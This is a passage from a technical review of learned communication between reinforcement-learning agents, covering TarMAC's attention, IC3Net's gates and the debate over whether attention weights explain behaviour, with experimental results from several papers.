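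These gradients start from a central critic, which TarMAC uses only during training. According to Das and colleagues, the policy gradient is much less noisy than with a separate critic for each agent, because the central critic takes the other agents' actions into account. After training, a receiver can compute its attention weights from its own query and the signatures it has received.

### A second round before acting

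TarMAC agents can exchange messages more than once between actions. After the first round, agent $j$ merges the combined message with its hidden state:

$$h_j' = \tanh\left(W\,[\,c_j \,\Vert\, h_j\,]\right),$$

where $\Vert$ joins the two vectors end to end and $W$ is a learned matrix. The agent computes a new signature, value and query from $h_j'$, and the exchange repeats. The designers choose the number of rounds in advance.

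A second round lets an agent's query depend on the messages it received in the first. A car might learn in the first round that the junction ahead is busy, then give more weight to the cars closest to that junction. Agent 2's new value can also include information it received from agent 3, so a high weight on agent 2 in the second round doesn't show whose observation the receiver is using.

Extra rounds of communication can help other architectures too. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (Zhang, Zhong and Yu, 2026) compared one and two rounds for TarMAC, CommNet and three other methods on the easy traffic grid. A second round generally raised the final success rate but required more messages and computation.

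### Earlier uses of attention: VAIN and ATOC

TarMAC was not the first system to replace CommNet's average with attention. Hoshen (2017), in *VAIN*, gave each agent a content vector and a separate attention vector $a_i$ of ten numbers, and based the weights on the distance between attention vectors:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert a_i - a_j\rVert^2)}{\sum_l \exp(-\lVert a_i - a_l\rVert^2)}, \qquad w_{ii} = 0 .$$

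Expanding the square gives $2a_i\cdot a_j - \lVert a_i\rVert^2 - \lVert a_j\rVert^2$. Since $\lVert a_i\rVert^2$ is the same for every sender, it cancels out of the fraction. VAIN therefore also scores senders by a dot product, with a penalty for long vectors, but each agent uses a single vector as both signature and query, so the score between two agents is the same in both directions. An agent that seeks blue can match one that has found it only if their attention vectors are close, and then the finder also scores the seeker highly. With TarMAC's separate vectors, the finder's signature can match queries for blue while its own query matches something else.

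VAIN also differed in purpose, because Hoshen trained it by supervised learning to predict what would happen next, so its agents did not choose actions or earn rewards. In positions from 10,000 chess games, VAIN treated each piece as an agent and correctly picked the next piece to move 30.1% of the time, compared with 27.2% for CommNet. It was barely better at predicting the movements of football players, with a mean error of 1.03 metres against 1.04. With 50 bouncing balls, its error was 0.135 and CommNet's was 0.510, but for this task Hoshen also replaced the weighted average with a weighted sum, so attention was not the only difference. He concluded that attention helps most when only a few agents matter to each receiver, as with balls about to collide. Averaging can work well when many agents matter about equally.

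*Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018) uses attention to decide when agents should communicate. In its system, ATOC, a small network takes an agent's hidden vector every 15 steps and estimates whether communication would help. If so, the agent forms a group with a limited number of nearby agents it can see. A recurrent network combines the group's vectors, running through the agents in both directions. An agent that belongs to two groups can carry information from one to the other. ATOC therefore never computes a weight for each message, and proximity largely determines which agents communicate with each other.

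Jiang and Lu trained the attention network to predict the difference in expected return between the actions a group chose after communicating and the actions its members would have chosen alone. They rescaled this difference to lie between 0 and 1.

Jiang and Lu's tests used much larger teams than TarMAC's. When 50 agents had to spread out over 50 landmarks, ATOC agents occupied 92% of them, compared with 22% for agents trained without communication and 12% for CommNet agents. They think CommNet did poorly because it averages messages, so those from distant agents obscure the few that matter. ATOC differs from CommNet in its attention network, its groups and how it combines vectors, so the comparison doesn't show how much each part contributed.

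### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

Das and colleagues tested TarMAC in three kinds of cooperative world. The first was made by turning SHAPES, a set of images of coloured shapes, into grids that agents could explore. Each of four agents saw the 5×5 cells around it and its own coordinates, and had to reach a cell of a given colour. The reward at each step was the share of agents at their goals. The second world was the traffic junction. The third, House3D, was a set of simulated homes where four agents had to find a fireplace using only a first-person camera view. An episode succeeded if all four finished within half a metre of the fireplace in at most 500 steps.

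| Task | No communication (% success) | Averaged messages | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES 30×30, all seek red | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| SHAPES 50×50, all seek red | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| SHAPES 50×50, goals red, red, green, blue | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Traffic junction, easy | 84.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Traffic junction, hard | 74.1 | 78.9 | 84.6 (one round), 97.1 (two rounds) |
| House3D, all seek the fireplace | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |

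The middle column shows CommNet in the traffic rows. In the SHAPES and House3D rows, it shows TarMAC with a plain average instead of attention, which isolates the effect of the attention weights.

Attention did not help in SHAPES when all the agents were looking for red. They all needed the same fact, so there was little reason to weight messages differently for each receiver. When the goals differed, attention raised the success rate from 82.4% to 85.8%. This gain is consistent with that explanation, but the standard errors over five training runs were 2.1 and 2.5 points, so the 3.4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

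The House3D result complicates this explanation, because attention seemed to help there even though all four agents had the same goal. It raised the success rate by 4.6 points and cut the average number of steps from 101.3 to 82.5. Communication itself reduced the number of steps more, since agents without it took an average of 186.5.

The largest improvement came on the hard traffic grid, but attention may not be the main reason. With one round of communication, TarMAC succeeded in 84.6% of episodes (standard error 3.2 points), 5.7 points more than CommNet. A second round added 12.5 points, bringing success to 97.1%. Das and colleagues did not report a two-round version of TarMAC without attention on this grid, so the two-round result measures the combined effect of attention and repeated exchange. More than two rounds brought no further gain.

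CommNet's scores of 99.7% and 78.9% match the failure rates of 0.3% and 21.1% that Sukhbaatar and colleagues published in 2016. Das and colleagues therefore seem to have taken the scores from that study. If so, the gap between TarMAC and CommNet also reflects differences in training, including TarMAC's central critic.

### Messages of one number

On the hard traffic grid, Das and colleagues also varied the length of the value from 1 to 64 numbers. A single number worked almost as well as 64, and adding a second round of communication helped far more than lengthening the value. They suggest that a single number works so well because its possible values can be divided into enough ranges to cover everything the cars need to communicate.

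A single-number message is easy to plot but can still be hard to interpret, because the number can hold a complicated code. The hard grid has 18×18 = 324 cells, so there are 648 combinations of a car's cell and its next action, *gas* or *brake*. A sender could give each combination its own number between −1 and 1, with gaps of about 0.003. Neighbouring numbers could then stand for cars at opposite ends of the grid, and another training run could arrange them in a different order.

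Such a fine code would be fragile, because the receiver gets a weighted average of the messages. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two cars, the average could equal the number for a third situation. The code would work only when a receiver gave nearly all its weight to one sender, or when context resolved the ambiguity. The cars may instead have used a simple signal, such as a higher number for a more urgent need to brake. High performance with short messages is compatible with both possibilities.

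The signature can also carry information. The experiment changed the length of the value, but a sender normally also transmits a 16-number signature. Two cars that send the same value with different signatures can affect the receiver differently, because the signature changes the weights and therefore the average. An observer who recorded only the one-number value would miss this.

### Attention-based designs since TarMAC

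Many newer systems restrict which agents a receiver can attend to. TarMAC compares every query with every signature, which takes 400 comparisons per round for 20 cars. Wittner regards such pairwise scores as a substantial computational burden in both training and use. Hoshen was less concerned, because comparing two short vectors takes much less work than running a network for every pair of agents. He suggested that only teams of more than about 1,000 agents should restrict attention to the closest matches.

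Communication range can be a more serious constraint than computation. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Intelligent Information Aggregation*, Nayak, Choi and colleagues (2023) criticise TarMAC and ATOC for not restricting who can communicate with whom. The criticism fits TarMAC better, since ATOC agents choose partners only from the agents they can see. In Nayak and colleagues' system, each agent attends only to agents, obstacles and goals within a sensing radius, and the attention score takes their distance into account.

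Agents with a short range can reach distant teammates by relaying information. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, agents learn without a central critic. Each has its own attention parameters and regularly averages them with those of its neighbours, and an extra training term encourages neighbours to represent the overall situation similarly. On two of the hardest StarCraft maps, with the communication range cut from 9 units to 4, the teams won 77% and 91% of battles when messages travelled only to direct neighbours, and 84% and 93% with as many relays as there were agents.

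Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead apply a cut-off to the attention scores, which lie between 0 and 1. A message that scores below the cut-off has no effect, whereas TarMAC would still give it a small weight. Cut-offs of 0.5 or 0.7 generally worked best, and 0.9 tended to hurt performance by removing too much. Unusually, the system also uses the combined message as a query over the objects in the receiver's own view, so messages can change which of its own observations the receiver relies on.

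In TarMAC, a sender's value is the same for every receiver. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a system that instead computes a separate vector for each ordered pair of agents before weighting them, so one sender can contribute different content to different receivers. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, use multi-headed attention, which computes several sets of weights in parallel so that a receiver can draw on two teammates separately instead of averaging them together. Their simulated football players beat teams trained with two established algorithms, but the system relies on central control even after training.

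Some systems also let agents learn to attend to a specific teammate. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) uses a Transformer, a network of stacked attention layers, to process each agent's previous action and internal state together with a fixed code for that agent's number. A receiver can therefore learn to attend to agent 3 whatever agent 3 is doing. The designers choose whom each agent may attend to, from the whole team to only itself, in which case there is no communication.

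Researchers have also added training objectives that directly shape the content of messages. Zhu and colleagues train a temporary extra network to predict the senders' actions from their messages, and removing it slowed learning or lowered the win rate. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses messages that get cut off in transit. Its agents generate a message piece by piece, and training encourages the first part to be useful without the rest. This made performance more reliable when bandwidth was scarcest, but the average return was merely competitive with other methods.

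Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, combine attention with a network that must predict an agent's next observation from earlier observations and messages. They compared their system, MARC, with TarMAC and CommNet in a version of predator-prey where four agents hunt two moving prey and at least two agents are needed for a catch. The team loses reward whenever an agent attempts a catch alone. TarMAC achieved a positive reward at the lowest penalty but failed at the two higher ones, where only MARC and CommNet succeeded. Replacing an average with attention therefore does not guarantee better teamwork, although the training method may have contributed to TarMAC's failure. Pina and colleagues trained it with QMIX, which learns values, instead of its original policy gradient and critic.

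## What gates and attention weights show about who talks to whom

To find out which agents are communicating, researchers usually inspect gates, which record whether an agent sent a message at a given step, or attention weights. Both are easier to interpret than the messages themselves because the network's designers decided what these numbers mean. It is less clear whether an open gate or a high weight means that a message mattered to the agent receiving it.

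### IC3Net: learning when to stay silent

Singh and colleagues added a gate to CommNet and called the result IC3Net. At each step, a small network reads the agent's hidden state and gives one probability for sending and one for staying silent. The agent samples its choice, $g = 1$ or $g = 0$, and agent $j$ then receives

$$c_j^{t+1} = \frac{1}{J-1}\; C \sum_{k \neq j} g_k^{t+1}\, h_k^{t+1},$$

where $C$ is a learned matrix. The divisor counts all the other agents, including the silent ones. Silence therefore has the same effect as sending a vector of zeros, and if only one of nine teammates sends, the receiver gets a ninth of that agent's vector.

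Backpropagation cannot pass through a sampled yes-or-no choice, so Singh and colleagues trained the gate with REINFORCE, as if sending were another action. They also gave each agent its own reward instead of the team's average, so an agent can learn to close its gate when silence benefits it at the others' expense.

To see what the gates learned, the researchers turned the prey in predator-prey into a learning agent with its own gate. The prey couldn't move and earned 0.05 per step until a predator reached it. It learned to stay silent in every setting, since a message could help the predators find it. Predators kept their gates open almost all the time in the cooperative setting, less often in the mixed one and rarely in the competitive one. Competing predators communicated while searching and stopped once they had reached the prey. This fits the competitive rewards, because sharing information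 can shorten the search for everyone, but a predator on the prey loses reward when others join it. The gates behaved similarly when StarCraft units searched a larger map for an enemy.

These gates are easy to interpret because the rewards predict when each agent should be silent. But the prey took longer to fall silent in the cooperative setting. All the agents shared one set of parameters, so training that opened the predators' gates also tended to open the prey's. For a while, the prey's gate was open because open gates helped the predators.

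IC3Net's higher scores are weaker evidence that the gate helps. On the standard traffic grid, IC3Net succeeded in 89.3% of episodes and CommNet in 54.3%, but Singh and colleagues had fixed IC3Net's gates open for this task, and they attribute the improvement to individual rewards. With ten predators in the mixed setting, IC3Net needed 52.4 steps, CommNet needed 76.5, and agents with individual rewards but no communication needed 75.0. Communication evidently helped once agents had individual rewards. The researchers did not report a version with individual rewards and permanently open gates for this task, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

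### Messages that nobody needs

When sending is free, agents have little reason to close their gates. Vijay and colleagues showed this in the game where one of five agents knows which action earns a reward. A single broadcast from that agent would be enough, and the other four have nothing to report. The researchers compared gates trained on reward alone, as in IC3Net, with gates that also incurred a penalty for each message. The penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times the number of messages from the reward. Their results for a version of TarMAC were:

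| Gate | Messages sent by the informed agent | Messages sent by each other agent | Reward of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 | 17.9 |
| Trained on reward alone | 63.9 | 46.1 | 18.1 |
| With penalty, trained by REINFORCE | 6.5 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| With penalty, trained by Gumbel-softmax | 3.4 | 0.1 | 12.7 |

Without a penalty, agents that knew nothing still sent about 60% of possible messages. An open gate is therefore poor evidence that the sender had something useful to report. The penalty makes an open gate more informative, but it can also suppress messages the team needs, as the lower reward in the last row suggests. Agents may also close their gates before they have learned to write useful messages. To prevent this, Vijay and colleagues removed the penalty in half of the training episodes and told the agents which kind of episode they were in.

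In predator-prey, a light penalty cut TarMAC's traffic from 711 messages per episode to 182, while success went from 81% to 83%. A penalty ten times as large cut traffic to about 7 messages and success to 21%.

A low message rate does not prove that agents have learned when to communicate. Vijay and colleagues tested this with two agents that each knew only the other's destination, which could change during the episode. Agents whose gates opened at random half the time took 18.7 steps to finish. ETC-Net, an earlier system with learned gates, took 16.5 steps and sent messages 46% of the time, so its gates were only slightly better than random gates at a similar rate. Learning made a clearer difference at a message rate of about 15%, where agents took 17.9 steps with learned gates and 29.4 with random ones.

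The same researchers also trained a separate gate for each pair of agents. In a game with three pairs, one member of each pair held a secret that only its partner needed. In the run they plotted, only the agents with secrets sent messages, and only to their partners. This is unusually direct evidence that gates can show who needs to talk to whom, because the right answer was known in advance. But not every run was like this. Across runs of this version, agents without secrets sent an average of 6.2 messages (standard deviation 8.4), compared with 10.7 from agents with secrets.

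In some systems, an agent's gate can close for reasons other than having nothing new to report. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), the gate depends on the agent's observation, hidden state and recent communication, and each agent tracks how much bandwidth it has used, so an agent might stay silent because it has already sent a lot. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (Dolan, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that act at different times and can exchange information only if they are close together and active at the same step. Their system achieved success and collision rates similar to those of leading alternatives with 26% fewer messages. Links between these agents depend on distance and timing, so one cannot infer from a missing link whether either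 agent had something to communicate.

### Gating by difference in beliefs

A gate trained on reward gives no reason for its decisions. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, proposes a rule that does: two agents should communicate when they disagree about the state of the world. Each agent's hidden state passes through a small layer and a softmax to produce a "belief" $b$, a list of eight probabilities. Agent $i$ communicates with agent $j$ if

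$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_i \,\Vert\, b_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} b_i(k) \log \frac{b_i(k)}{b_j(k)} > \epsilon .$$

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they become more different. The rule uses beliefs from the previous step, and the designer sets the threshold $\epsilon$.

The divergence depends on the order of the two beliefs, which can produce odd results. Suppose there are only two categories, and one agent is fairly sure, with the belief $(0.9, 0.1)$, while another is undecided, with $(0.5, 0.5)$. The divergence is 0.37 from the sure agent to the undecided one and 0.51 in the other direction. At a threshold of 0.5, the undecided agent would send a message to the sure one and get nothing back.

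In the mixed version of predator-prey with ten agents, agents using Kaman's best threshold, 0.5, averaged 73.8 steps and succeeded in 42% of episodes, compared with 75.3 steps and 31% for IC3Net. The difference in steps is about as large as the variation between runs, and Kaman chose the threshold after trying four values on the same task. With five agents on the smaller grid, IC3Net had a slightly higher success rate than Kaman's rule at every threshold. On the larger grid, the message rate varied more over training under Kaman's rule than under IC3Net's gate (standard deviation 0.17 compared with 0.15), although Kaman criticises that gate for its fluctuating message rate.

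There are also reasons to doubt the proposed interpretation. The eight categories have no labels, so a gate can show that two beliefs differ but not what they differ about. Kaman says that reward shapes the beliefs through the policy, but it is unclear how that training signal would reach the layer that produces the beliefs, because the policy takes the hidden state directly as input and the gate passes back no gradient. In a third task, the gates stayed open at every step and the average reward still improved, so selective communication cannot explain that gain.

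Kaman's experiments also cast doubt on the earlier comparison. IC3Net took about 75 steps in all five runs on the large grid, whereas Singh and colleagues had reported 52.4. Kaman suspects that Singh and colleagues used settings they did not report.

### Why attention leaks

A TarMAC agent without a gate cannot withhold a message from a particular receiver. The softmax makes every weight positive, however low the score. A message that scores 5 points below another still gets about 0.7% of the other's weight. The sender does not fully control the score, because it also depends on the receiver's query. Das and colleagues point out that in a competitive task this leakage could give away an agent's strategy. The receiver also computes the weights only after the whole message has arrived, so a low weight limits how much of the message its trained network uses but does not keep the content secret.

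A gate can set a message's contribution to exactly zero. Das and colleagues combined IC3Net with TarMAC, using IC3Net's gate to decide whether an agent sends a message and replacing IC3Net's average with TarMAC's attention. Zhang and colleagues describe G2ANet, which uses attention in two stages. The first makes a yes-or-no decision about whether communication should occur, and the second gives the messages graded weights.

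The combination of IC3Net and TarMAC reduced the average number of steps in the mixed version of predator-prey:

| System | 3 agents, 5×5 grid | 5 agents, 10×10 grid | 10 agents, 20×20 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 9.1 | 13.1 | 76.5 |
| IC3Net | 8.9 | 13.0 | 52.4 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC | 8.3 | 12.7 | 41.7 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC, two rounds | 7.2 | not reported | 35.6 |

With ten agents, attention saved an average of nearly 11 steps over three runs, and a second round of messages saved another 6. The reported uncertainty is 5.8 steps for the one-round version and 4.0 for the two-round version. The scores for CommNet and IC3Net match those of Singh and colleagues, so Kaman's failure to reproduce IC3Net's result also makes the size of this improvement uncertain. The table does not show whether the gate prevents harmful leaks, because predators in the mixed setting lose nothing by helping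 one another.

### TarMAC's attention maps

Das and colleagues describe TarMAC's attention as interpretable and support this with observations from two tasks. In SHAPES, they traced one episode in which agents 1 and 2 were looking for red, agent 3 for green and agent 4 for blue. Agent 4 started on a red patch, and at the next step agents 1 and 2 gave its message a high weight. Agent 3 had already found green and attended mainly to itself. At step 6, as described earlier, agent 4 attended to agent 2 while agent 2 was crossing blue. Two steps later, agent 1 reached red, and agents 1 and 2 shifted their attention to agent 1's message. By step 21, all four had reached their goals and were mostly attending to themselves.

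In this trace, attention goes to whichever agent has found the colour the receiver needs. But the trace covers only one episode, and Das and colleagues did not report how often the pattern occurred.

Das and colleagues averaged TarMAC's attention by location on the hard traffic grid. Cars received the most attention in the inner part of the grid, between one junction and the next. The researchers think these cars have the most relevant view for avoiding collisions. The number of cars that received a weight above 0.1 had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the number of cars present, or 0.53 when they allowed three steps for news of a change in traffic to spread. They conclude that TarMAC adapts to the size of the team.

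A positive correlation can arise without any targeting, so it does not show that the cars chose whom to attend to. If a receiver spreads its attention evenly over eight cars, each gets a weight of 0.125, which is above the cut-off, and all eight count as attended to. With fewer than ten cars, this count always equals the number present, so plain averaging would produce a perfect correlation. With twelve cars, each gets 0.083 and none of them counts, so the result depends heavily on the cut-off.

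None of these observations involved changing a message to see what the receiver did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating communication by removing, delaying, corrupting or restricting messages. Without such a test, the map of the traffic grid shows where the most heavily weighted cars were, but not whether their messages caused other cars to brake.

### From weight to influence

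Zhang and colleagues write that attention weights directly affect how strongly each message influences the receiver's internal state and later actions. This is true if all else is equal, but the receiver gets each message's value multiplied by its weight, so the size of the value also matters. A weight of 0.8 on a value of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, about six times as long.

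Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this pattern in BERT, a language model built from attention layers. BERT often gives very high weights to a marker that separates two passages of text, although earlier work had found that changing these weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each vector after BERT had transformed it for the sum. For the separator, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, meaning that vectors with higher weights tended to be shorter. The separator contributed little despite its high weights. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06, so weights are not always misleading in this way.

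A similar case can arise when gates are combined with attention. In the version of TarMAC that Vijay and colleagues used, a vector of zeros stands in for a missing message. Its score is zero, so it contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax and still receives weight. If one sender has a score of 2 and eight other agents are silent, an attention map would show 48% of the weight on the sender and 52% on the silent agents. Vijay and colleagues suspected that the softmax was interfering with gating, and in this game they got better results by computing each weight independently.

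A high weight on an empty message, whose value is near zero, can still be a way of weakening the other messages, because it leaves less weight for them. In the example above, the silent agents cut the only real message to about half its strength. TarMAC agents can similarly weaken the messages they receive from others by attending to themselves.

Measuring the length of each attention-weighted value vector would improve on TarMAC's attention maps, but it would not show how much a message influences the receiver. Two long vectors can cancel out, the receiver's network may ignore the direction in which a vector points, and the receiver may choose the same action whatever the message contains.

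An attention weight also doesn't identify the content of a message. If agent 4 attends to agent 2, the message might contain agent 2's position or its next move. Attention is more revealing when agents attend to parts of an observation instead of to senders. In *Emergent Communication with Attention* (Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky, 2023), agents described pictures of two items of clothing, and the speaker usually attended to one item as it chose each symbol.

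### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language-model researchers have argued over similar inferences for years. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined recurrent networks that read a text, combine their word vectors by attention and predict, for example, whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if the weights explained the prediction, the words with the highest weights should affect it most, and attending to very different words should change it.

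Neither expectation held consistently. For one set of film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance was 0.37, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For posts about baseball and hockey, it was about 0.1. Randomly shuffling the weights often changed the prediction little. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and produced essentially the same score.

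In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence of weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They replied that a network computes its weights with a component trained alongside the rest, so weights that someone inserts for a single review do not come from any working model. They also argued that another possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

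They then trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. To test whether these weights were as useful as the originals, they passed each set to a simpler network that processed every word separately. When this network predicted diabetes from hospital notes, it scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal ones. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words mattered. In a similar test on anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

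Others have questioned whether attention is the right tool. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods, which researchers designed for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where the weights did agree with measures of importance. They tested whether such explanations increased people's trust in a model and reliance on it, and concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the dispute is unlikely to end soon.

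Jain and Wallace found much better agreement on the film reviews when each vector represented a single word (0.65) than when the vectors came from a recurrent network (0.37). A recurrent network's vectors can also contain information from the surrounding words, so the weight on a vector can't be attributed to one word alone. TarMAC's messages have the same problem even with a single round of communication, because a sender's hidden state includes what it heard from others at earlier steps.

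Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed a simple preliminary check: train the same model with equal weights. If it performs as well, they write, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In SHAPES, TarMAC's learned weights had no clear advantage over a plain average, even when the agents had different goals. The weights may still accurately describe whom the agents attended to, but the evidence that they needed to is weak.

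### Testing explanations of multi-agent policies

In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) tested whether attention weights identify the links that shape agents' behaviour. They treated the team as a graph in which every agent could receive messages from every other, and trained policies with one attention layer for teams of three, four and five. In the navigation task, agents that could not see one another had to reach separate goals without colliding. In the passage task, they had to move through a narrow gap in a wall and return to their formation on the other side. In the discovery task, at least two agents had to meet at a hidden landmark.

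The researchers compared three methods of explaining a policy's output at a given step. Attention Explainer treats each link's attention weight as its importance. GNNExplainer searches for a number between 0 and 1 for each link, so that the weighted graph preserves as much information about the output as possible. GraphMask either keeps or removes each link, and looks for the smallest set of links that leaves the output nearly unchanged.

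To score an explanation, the researchers ran the policy on two altered graphs. Let $F(G)$ be the output with all the links, $F(G_S)$ the output with only the links in the explanation, and $F(G \setminus G_S)$ the output with only what the explanation leaves out. The scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = |F(G) - F(G \setminus G_S)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = |F(G) - F(G_S)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_\Delta = \mathrm{Fid}_+ - \mathrm{Fid}_- .$$

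A high $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ means the policy depended on the highlighted links, and a low $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ means those links alone nearly reproduce its output. Suppose an agent's output is 1.0 with all the links, 0.9 with only the highlighted ones and 0.2 with those removed. Then $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is 0.8, $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is 0.1 and the difference is 0.7. Another score, unfaithfulness, is $1 - \exp(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F(G) \Vert F(G_S)))$. It is 0 when the explanation reproduces the policy's output distribution exactly and approaches 1 as the two distributions diverge.

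Kailas and colleagues also trained policies to concentrate their attention. They added a penalty, $\lambda H(\alpha)$, to the training loss, where $H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$ is the entropy of the weights. Four equal weights have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.17. They set $\lambda$ to 10 for navigation and 50 for the other tasks, and ran 50 episodes for each combination of conditions. The explanations ranked as follows:

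| Explanation method | $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ without penalty | $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ with penalty | Unfaithfulness without penalty | Unfaithfulness with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Explainer | Middle | Best | Close to GNNExplainer | Best |
| GNNExplainer | Best | Middle, mixed effect | Close to Attention Explainer | Middle, mixed effect |
| GraphMask | Worst | Worst, no clear change | Worst | Worst, but improved |

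Without the penalty, attention weights were therefore a reasonable guide to the important links, but a search method was usually a better guide. Attention was slightly more faithful than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly less faithful in the other four. With the penalty, the raw attention weights became the best explanation in every task.

Kailas and colleagues report that the penalty caused little or no loss of performance. The table below gives the results without and with the penalty. In navigation and passage, success is the share of agents that reached their goals, and in discovery it is the share of episodes in which the team found the landmark.

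| Task | Measure | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Success | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.96 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| Navigation | Steps | 48 → 49 | 61 → 64 | 201 → 176 |
| Passage | Success | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.91 → 0.99 |
| Passage | Steps | 45 → 49 | 120 → 120 | 85 → 100 |
| Discovery | Success | 0.92 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| Discovery | Steps | 112 → 145 | 95 → 135 | 113 → 109 |

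Success rates mostly stayed about the same or improved, but some teams did worse on other measures. Discovery took about 30% longer with three agents and 40% longer with four, although the number of steps varied widely between episodes. In the passage task with four agents, average reward fell from 44.5 to 32.1, and the share of episodes without a collision between agents fell from 58% to 32%.

The penalty improves the explanations, perhaps because concentrated attention makes the policy depend on fewer links, which the weights then identify correctly. But part of the improvement may come from how the scores treat weights. If an agent spreads its attention evenly over four links, the explanation includes each link at a strength of 0.25, so removing it leaves each link at 0.75. When nearly all the weight falls on one link, the explanation and what remains after removing it are almost opposites,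 so the test can separate them more easily.

Kailas and colleagues argue mathematically that lower entropy increases the distance between the explanation and its complement. They measure this distance as $\sum_{i,j} |2\alpha_{ij} - 1|$, which is smallest when all the weights are equal and largest when each agent attends to only one link. The argument has a gap, because the distance does not change until some weight exceeds one half. With four links, weights of $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$ have half the entropy of equal weights but give the same distance.

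The advantage of attention weights also shrank when the researchers ran the navigation policies on larger teams than those used in training. As the teams grew, GNNExplainer did about as well as attention, even for policies trained with the penalty. Kailas and colleagues suggest that the penalty has less effect at team sizes not used in training.

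## What the learned messages encode

Gates and attention weights help show who communicates with whom, but not what the messages contain. The simplest way to study their content is to plot them and look for patterns. Matching groups of messages to particular situations gives stronger evidence. The strongest evidence comes from probes, which are small models trained to predict a fact from a message, as long as researchers compare the results with those for an untrained network.

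### Plotting messages

A message of 50 numbers is a point in a 50-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of such points varies most, and the first two can be the axes of a two-dimensional plot. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbouring points together. They often separate clusters more clearly than PCA, but the size of a cluster on the plot and its distance from other clusters mean little.

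Recent studies still rely on such plots. Pina and colleagues trained two agents to pass through a corridor too narrow for both, and used t-SNE to plot their messages from one successful episode. Each agent's message differed from step to step, and the researchers concluded that each message had a meaning tied to that step's observation. But an agent's observation changes as it moves, and even a network with random weights usually turns different observations into different vectors.

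Pina and colleagues also argue that their extra training term makes messages less ambiguous, because it narrowed the range of the numbers in them from about ±10 to ±4 and lowered their differential entropy from about 2.1 to 1.3. But differential entropy depends on scale, so dividing every number by 2.5 lowers it by 0.92 (in natural logarithms) without losing any information, since the receiver can multiply by 2.5 to recover the originals. A change of scale alone could therefore explain the whole drop.

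Zhu and colleagues used UMAP to compare their agents' messages with the internal vectors of a system that had no communication. The messages formed tighter clusters than those vectors, which they interpret as a shared communication pattern. One StarCraft task with fewer units formed its own cluster, and they suggest this may be because fewer agents communicated. But their system also trains messages to predict the sender's actions, and this alone could separate tasks that require different actions.

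A plot of messages is more informative when researchers relate each point to what the agent observed at the time, as *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022) does for traffic junction and predator-prey. Without this information, even messages that can be plotted without projection can be impossible to interpret, such as TarMAC's single-number messages, which worked almost as well as longer ones.

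### CommNet's messages in the traffic junction

Sukhbaatar and colleagues applied PCA to two vectors recorded for each CommNet car on the standard traffic grid: its hidden state $h$ and its contribution to the other cars' hidden states, $Ch$. The hidden states varied widely, but the contributions were much more clustered, and most were close to zero even when the hidden state was not. The researchers inferred that cars often send information only when others need it, possibly because the cars could not interpret an average to which all of them contributed at once.

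This contrast suggests that training shaped the channel, because a matrix $C$ with random weights would preserve much of the variety in the hidden states. A vector near zero can still be informative. If cars send large vectors only from certain cells, the receiver can infer from an average near zero that those cells are probably empty.

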